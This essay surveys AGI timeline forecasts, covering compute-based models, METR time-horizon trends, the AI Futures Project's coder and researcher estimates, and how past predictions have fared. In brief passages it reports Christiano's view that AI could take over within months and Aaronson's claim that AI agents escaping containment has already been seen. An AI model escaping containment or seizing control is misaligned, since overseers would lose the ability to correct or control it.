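Good short-term forecasters may not be good at predicting when AGI will arrive. Metaculus has a strong record on resolved questions, but most of those were about much more ordinary events. In one tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion. A small set of old predictions also provides some evidence that people tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked. In both the 2023 survey and LEAP's 2026 panel, the forecast was for AGI in 24 years.

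### Models based on computing power

Another approach is to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI, then work out when a company could afford it. The best-known version is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*. Cotra made several guesses at the amount needed, ranging from what a brain performs in one lifetime to what all of animal evolution performed. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. Her median estimate was around 2050.

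The calculation is simple once somebody has chosen the inputs. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year. If algorithms also become about three times as efficient each year, effective computing power grows at least twelvefold a year.

| AGI needs this much more than today's largest run | At 12 times a year | At 3 times a year |
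|---|---|---|
| A thousand times | 2.8 years | 6.3 years |
| A million times | 5.6 years | 12.6 years |
| A billion times | 8.3 years | 18.9 years |

Fast growth makes the date less sensitive to the requirement. In the middle column, a thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the date by less than three years. But companies can't multiply their budgets indefinitely, and once spending grows more slowly, the same error shifts it by more than six years.

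Cotra's growth assumptions proved too low, and analysts who use newer data in similar models now get dates around 2030. An advantage of the approach is that its assumptions are explicit, so other people can replace them. Its main weakness is that nobody knows whether the brain is a good guide to what an AI needs. Brains didn't evolve to minimize the computation needed for training, and a company might have enough computing power for years without finding the right method.

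### Extending a trend from 27 hours to a year

METR's time horizon gives forecasters a trend in AI's capabilities, not just its inputs. In November 2026, the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 74 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 6.2 times to reach a year of work.

If AI's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the latest rate from METR, it would reach one year in 22 months, in September 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take 43 months, until the middle of 2030.

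It's tempting to call an AI that can do a year's work AGI, but there are several reasons to be careful:

- **The tasks are narrow.** METR mostly tests software work that a program can mark. An AI could finish a year-long programming project and still be bad at running a school or judging a manuscript.
- **The success rate is only 50%.** In METR's original data, a model's 80% horizon was only about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. At that ratio, a model with a 2,000-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 400 hours.
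- **Real work is harder.** OpenAI's agents finished slightly under half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Starting from three hours instead of 27, the same calculation gives almost three years at the faster rate and five and a half at the slower one.
- **Nobody has measured anything close to 2,000 hours.** The calculation extends the line to tasks many times longer than those METR has used.

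Lifland and colleagues add that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to fully automate even coding, or whether any finite horizon would be. A person can keep working on something for decades, so an equally capable AI might have an unlimited time horizon. For the trend to reach that, each doubling would have to take less time than the last.

The target could also be too high. If the AI could manage splitting a year-long project into hundreds of short tasks, a company might get most of the benefit much earlier.

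Other trends don't lead to an AGI date. Mertens and colleagues, for example, project success rates on written office tasks in 2030, but an AI that produced acceptable text nearly every time might still be unable to do most jobs.

### How the AI Futures Project forecasts coding

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, combines trends with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. Its milestone for coding is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

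In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a simple way to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. It starts from the *uplift* AI gives to programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. On those estimates, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

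The result depends a great deal on the starting point, which is poorly known:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04, about the lowest Kokotajlo considers plausible | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 3.6 months | June 2027 |

The group also tried anchoring its full model to time horizons and to AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which it found mildly encouraging. But its members still disagreed, even though they had built the model together and were looking at the same evidence. After taking everything into account, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland was 90% confident that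 it would arrive by 2070.

### What changed in November 2026

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

The group now concentrated on the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. It estimated the date in several ways:

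| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point | Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
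| Tom Davidson's simple model | Software improvements alone can sustain the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The full model, filtered | Only simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The filtered version starts with the full model, which simulates many futures, each with different assumptions about factors such as the returns to research. The group discarded every simulation in which AI hadn't sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November, then looked at when SAR arrived in the rest. When it also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because the remaining simulations were accelerating more slowly.

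All the forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

The methods give fairly similar dates, but they aren't independent. Most depend on METR's report, Anthropic's internal figures or both, so an error in that data would move several dates at once. Filtering is less reassuring when the original model gave the result such a low probability. It assumes that the model's structure is right and only some of its numbers were wrong, and Lifland and colleagues admit that they haven't established why the model failed. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and said the modelling might contain mistakes, though probably not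 ones that would change the main conclusions.

Other people who took METR's findings seriously changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people overreacted to evidence they should have taken into account months earlier. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

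The year in a headline may not be the forecaster's median. According to a note later added to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

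### Differences of definition

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, by LEAP's definition | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AI meets the platform's own, less demanding criteria | About 2033 |
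| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Some of these forecasts can be right together. SAR only has to be better than humans at one job, AI research, so it could arrive in 2027 even if AI didn't meet LEAP's definition until much later. The forecasts also make different assumptions. The AI Futures Project leaves out a deliberate slowdown, while a LEAP expert could give a later date because they expect governments to restrict AI.

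Definitions explain only part of the difference, because the forecasters also disagree about how soon AI will be able to automate white-collar work. TED-AI would be able to automate all of it, so it would meet most of LEAP's definition. It might be too expensive at first, and the panel might need time to agree, which could add a few years. But the median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, while even the most cautious member of the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35% chance before 2028.

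A forecast that doesn't define AGI can't be compared with any of these. For example, the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* ends its predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" without specifying what would count as AGI (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*).

### Differences about the trend

LEAP also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Everyone answered the same question about the same graph, but the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

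When the survey began, the best 80% horizon was an hour and a half. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would happen in September 2027 even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. The experts' median therefore makes sense only if they expected progress to slow down a lot or didn't trust the graph.

Either could be reasonable. Companies might run short of money or chips, and a benchmark can improve faster than the ability it is meant to measure. But Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, which is a reason to want a specific argument before assuming a slowdown. Some of the disagreement comes from when the forecasts were made, since LEAP's panel answered before the mathematical proofs of the summer and autumn and before METR's report on Anthropic.

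### Differences about feedback

People who agree about today's trend can still disagree about whether it will speed up or slow down. Suppose the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. Each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before if AI speeds up AI research, or 10% more if new ideas get harder to find faster than AI can compensate.

| Target for the time horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | No change | Each doubling 10% longer |
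|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, one working year | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 200,000 hours, a hundred working years | 27 months | 46 months | 87 months |

Feedback changes the date for the easier target by about a year and the date for the harder one by five. In the accelerating case, the horizon would in theory pass every finite length within three years. So beliefs about feedback matter most to people who use a demanding definition of AGI or are trying to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

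These beliefs vary widely even among people who study the subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. When the study asked forecasters to suppose that AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%.

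*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar split in interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could in principle improve itself recursively, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more because they see new models first. People who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join those companies.

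## How have the predictions fared?

Some predictions about AI are now old enough to check. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online list of AGI forecasts, lists this prediction as wrong because no machine could do this in 1985.

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many old forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy. He found nearly the same sentence in a 1960 text, where Simon added that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as some manual work and some face-to-face services. So Simon didn't expect people to run out of work, although the quotation alone suggests he did. But he was far too optimistic about what machines would be able to do. In 1957 he had also predicted that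 a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

The other famous failed prediction may never have been made. In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, with genius following a few months later. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. In the same article, Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as fit to roam the Moon for months. Minsky did write in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". That prediction was wrong too, though it was vaguer and much less dramatic.

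Critics complain that the predicted dates keep getting later, and I. J. Good's did. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first date.

Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42%, correctly, in more than 50. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs answered Minsky's optimism with "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in 1965. Muehlhauser expected to find the attack weak but concluded that it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

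After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might soon see. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. People who say researchers have been promising AGI for seventy years are therefore mainly talking about a small group between 1956 and 1973 and the futurists who came later.

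### Is AGI always twenty years away?

The best-known study of these old predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range. Of the 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and these had clustered in much the same range.

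Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory, which they linked to the phrase "Rapture of the Nerds", that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's remaining lifespan for 55 predictions. Only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the wish to be saved doesn't seem to explain the dates.

The paper's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Good, Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong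 sorted the predictions again:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a lot, with people who worked on AGI the most optimistic, possibly because they knew more or because optimists choose that work. The data are sparse and come from a narrow circle. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the individual forecasts in an edited version of the collection came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

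People who always predict AGI in twenty years will eventually be right, even though the habit is a bad way to forecast. Someone who said in 2010 that AGI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting 2026 to 2035, where many current forecasts also fall.

Counting failed dates is also a poor way to judge how close AGI is. Until AGI arrives, every predicted date that has passed must be a miss, however good the reasoning behind it, and later dates haven't had a chance to fail. We would therefore see a long list of failures whether AGI was two years away or two hundred. The list does show that confident people can be badly wrong, which is a reason for wider error bars.

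The deadlines for several well-known predictions have not yet passed. Kurzweil has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people conversing with it in writing can't reliably tell it from a person. Turing had expected a 30% success rate by 2000. A table in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists Sam Altman as predicting AGI between 2027 and 2029, and Geoffrey Hinton between 2028 and 2030.

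### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Forecasts about particular tests and sums of money are more informative, because they could have turned out too high or too low.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 specialists and superforecasters. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

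| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results all depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasters made one large mistake about AI that affected all four forecasts. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about three chances in 100,000 of seeing all four, and the specialists' figures about one in 500.

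Both groups were less cautious about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the true figure was about 10,000. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend.

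More recent forecasts have also mostly been too slow. Todd reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and found that AI experts had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it even more. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but some of his own forecasts were still much too slow. The table adds results from the AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI analysed, and from the LEAP panel.

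| Who | When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |
| 421 people in the AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| The same people | Around the start of 2025 | 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, by the end of 2025 | 82% |
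| The same people | Around the start of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Todd | August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP's experts | Spring 2026 | An 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The LEAP panel had expected AI to take most of a year to reach the 3.1 hours that METR measured while the survey was still open. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

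The AI Digest respondents did best. On five tests of AI ability, their predictions were almost exactly right for two, too low for two, and too high for one, which tested fixing software bugs. Most of them expected AGI fairly soon, but that doesn't seem to explain their good results, since those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later.

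The survey respondents' revenue forecast was too low partly because they were given old data. Their starting figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Starting from the true figure and assuming threefold growth, the top of the range that many of them used, they would have forecast about $19 billion. That would still have been too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

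### Why was almost everyone too slow on mathematics?

In December 2024, researchers' median forecast for when a famous open problem would be solved was 2054, nearly thirty years away. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after that forecast. Todd had put the chance of something like this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Other groups' forecasts were closer, but still far off. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) shows a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. The question is still open because it requires an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The experts were right to think this more likely than not, but if the 60% was spread evenly over the fifteen years,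 they gave it only about a 4% chance of happening in the first year.

The LEAP question requires only that AI helped, so it should count as settled even if people did much of the work. The Dutch mathematicians Brune and van Erven (2026) list both the Navier–Stokes results and the Riemann hypothesis among problems resolved with substantial help from AI in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*. Mathematicians outside forecasting seem to have been just as surprised. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described most of them as "shocked and disoriented".

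Armstrong and Sotala gave a good explanation of why such events are hard to predict. They separated progress by *grind*, which needs a known amount of work and money, from progress by *insight*, which needs an idea nobody has had. People can often predict grind, as the makers of computer chips did for decades. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something whose date nobody could sensibly predict.

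AI has made this distinction less clear. A company can now give a model thousands of problems and pay for many attempts at each, so producing new ideas depends partly on how much computing power it buys.

Todd gives two further reasons for his own errors. Progress sped up in 2024, but early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also underestimated gains on tests where scores were still low. Going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

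### How have the boldest people done, on both sides?

Leaders of AI companies erred in the other direction. Todd found them a little too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By September 2026 it had resolved five of the eleven predictions it follows, and counted only the Olympiad gold medal as a success.

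The two verdicts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the ledger but as a near miss for Todd. The ledger also collects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely than most to be wrong.

| Who | When | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | Early 2025 | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Disputed |
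| Dario Amodei | Early 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within the year | Missed, though AI was writing most of the code at leading AI firms by June 2026 |
| Nate Silver | 2025 | AI needs 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters | Much too slow, on the main benchmark |
| Tyler Cowen | 2025 | AI needs one or two years to match them | About right, on the same benchmark |

Whether Amodei's prediction has come true depends on whose code counts. If only AI firms count, and "most" there means at least 90%, his prediction was perhaps a year too early. It may not have come true yet for the world's software as a whole.

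Todd's rule of thumb also works better for short forecasts than for long ones. Tripling a six-month forecast adds only a year, but tripling Musk's prediction of less than two years would make it about five, and a rule that allows that much delay could excuse almost any missed prediction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts a podcast disagreement between Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, and Tyler Cowen, an economist, about when AI would match top human forecasters. The institute has since published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, based on its benchmark of real-world questions. Superforecasters, who underestimated AI more than the specialists did, therefore probably underestimated how soon it would match them at forecasting.

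Predictions that AI will stall are harder to score, because they seldom include a date or a measure. In March 2022, Gary Marcus suggested in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that deep learning might already be close to diminishing returns. Since then, AI has gone from failing at school arithmetic to proving famous theorems. Marcus could reply that the newer systems add reasoning steps and outside tools to deep learning, and that he had argued for combining approaches. But if the essay is read as a forecast that progress would slow, it was wrong.

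In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. It came true within about fourteen months.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) accuses sceptics of playing a "shell game" in which, each time AI does something dramatic, they say nobody ever denied it could and name another feat that would change their minds. He recalls that twenty years ago sceptical academics, himself included, said a superintelligence wouldn't emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They expected people to see AI agents escaping from containment and solving the Clay Institute's mathematics problems first, and said that would be the time to panic.

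Both signs have now appeared, and Aaronson concludes that "the wild prophecies have come true". But the old sceptical view was partly a forecast that warnings would come before any takeover, and that part has held up well. If Aaronson describes the sceptics fairly, their error is ignoring signs they chose themselves. He doesn't name any of them when he makes this criticism, so it's hard to know how many people it applies to.

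Sceptics have also been right in some cases, such as when they doubted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is among the easiest forecasts to check because it gives a month-by-month scenario with numbers. In the scenario, AI takes over its own development during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its writers, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

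They worked out a pace for each prediction. At a pace of 65%, something the scenario predicted for 13 months after publication took 20 months. In February 2026 they put the overall pace on numerical predictions at about 65%. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July, after more data came in, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
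| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The largest AI company's yearly revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The valuation reached the predicted level four months late. The rise took six months instead of the two in the scenario, so the pace was about a third of what was predicted. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario's forecast, even though many people had thought the scenario absurdly fast.

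Even a careful grade can depend heavily on which curve counts as the prediction and how the results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions would also have raised their overall estimate from about 65% of the predicted pace to 75%, or to 84% with the median. They used the lower figure because they thought it was the better guide.

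*AI 2027*'s writers graded their descriptions of the world more favorably, judging most of them to be on pace. *AI 2027* had said that coding agents would function "more like employees" during 2025, and its writers called this fairly accurate, citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's Claude Code. AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's very similar prediction as a miss. The graders had the same evidence but disagreed about how much an agent must do to count as having joined the workforce.

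At a steady 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff, which takes a year in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 80%, in the middle of the August range, it would run from mid-2027 to about September 2028. These calculations assume that the rest of the scenario is right, including the part where AI improves itself to superintelligence, which nobody has been able to test.

### Are the changing dates a sign of learning?

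The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has changed its predicted dates repeatedly. In December 2025 it published a new model that moved them later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved them earlier again, and two more updates did the same.

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 | A new model |
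| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster, better coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

A forecaster who uses evidence well should be surprised about equally often in each direction. If Kokotajlo could tell that his next revision would bring the date forward, he should bring it forward now. A date that keeps moving the same way is therefore more suspicious than one that goes back and forth. Good's dates kept moving later. In recent years, Metaculus's median and the surveys of AI researchers have moved much earlier, which suggests that those forecasters were slow to accept what they were seeing. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has moved its dates in both directions.

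One reason for the April changes was a shorter estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo cut his from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. By November METR had measured about 3.6 months. The group was learning on this point, since both revisions were in the right direction, though slightly too small.

In April, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AI would need before it could take over coding. He cut it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by around six months, perhaps a third of his whole revision. The change rests on his impression of one model, which may have been correct but which nobody else can check.

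The medians also make the forecasts seem more certain than they are. Lifland's range in August ran from 2027 to 2070, so the half-year change in his median since April was very small relative to that range.

The November revision is the hardest to judge. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The group had been saying since February that events were behind the scenario, so this was a reversal on the measure most important to its argument.

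The large response was reasonable if METR's estimate is about right. But if later measurements put the total speed-up near 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, the dates will have to move later and the November revision will look mostly like noise. If they support a speed-up of two times or more, the revision will look like the group's overdue correction. By the end of 2027 everyone will know whether the forecast itself was right.

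### Better at tests than at changing the world?

Forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but nearly all of them were right that it wouldn't have large effects on employment or total output by now. Some overestimated its other effects. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. The *State of AI Report* predicted that AI agents would account for more than 5% of online sales at big retailers, but Lee reports that their share was lower.

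Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. A strong objection is that by July 2026 customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic far more than almost anyone had expected, and they presumably found the products useful.

The two can be compatible because the economy is so large. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3% of that, and some of the revenue came from other countries. Revenue could grow several-fold again and still be weak evidence about the economy as a whole. AI has also spread into work faster than forecasters expected, though from a small base. Most of them expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

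The correct forecast about jobs is therefore weak support for people who expect AI's effects to take decades. Todd, who thinks AGI may come soon, also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, so the forecast can't show which side is right. A better test would be a forecast for a year when one side expects upheaval and the other doesn't, but hardly any such forecasts can be checked yet.

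Accurate predictions of next year's AI test scores may not help much in judging whose long-term forecasts are right. In the 2022 tournament, Forecasting Research Institute researchers found no consistent link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views of long-term risks.

### Who chose the questions?

Almost every scorecard comes from someone with a stake in the result. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, chose which forecasts to review. The *AI 2027* group graded its own forecasts and also took part in Epoch AI's analysis of the survey that AI Digest had designed around the kind of future *AI 2027* describes. This doesn't mean the grading was dishonest, and both Todd and the *AI 2027* group published misses of their own.

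The choice of period also matters. Progress was unusually fast during Todd's 18 months, so forecasts that continued the older trend were bound to look too slow. In a review of 1965 to 1985, optimists would have looked badly wrong. Tests can also bias the result, because researchers tend to write questions about abilities that are already improving and seldom about things AI has shown no sign of doing.

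Setting a strict standard in advance makes it somewhat harder to claim success too easily. The *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions every year, and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them came true. Lee reports that, by this standard, two of its ten predictions for the past year were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. Its missed forecast about online shopping was useful because it set a 5% threshold. Without one, a few purchases by AI agents might have been enough to claim success.

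Sarma and colleagues say that too few of the field's forecasts have been settled to show whose probabilities deserve trust, and that no independent party has properly tested the most influential models. The next large set of answers will come in 2030, when more questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%.
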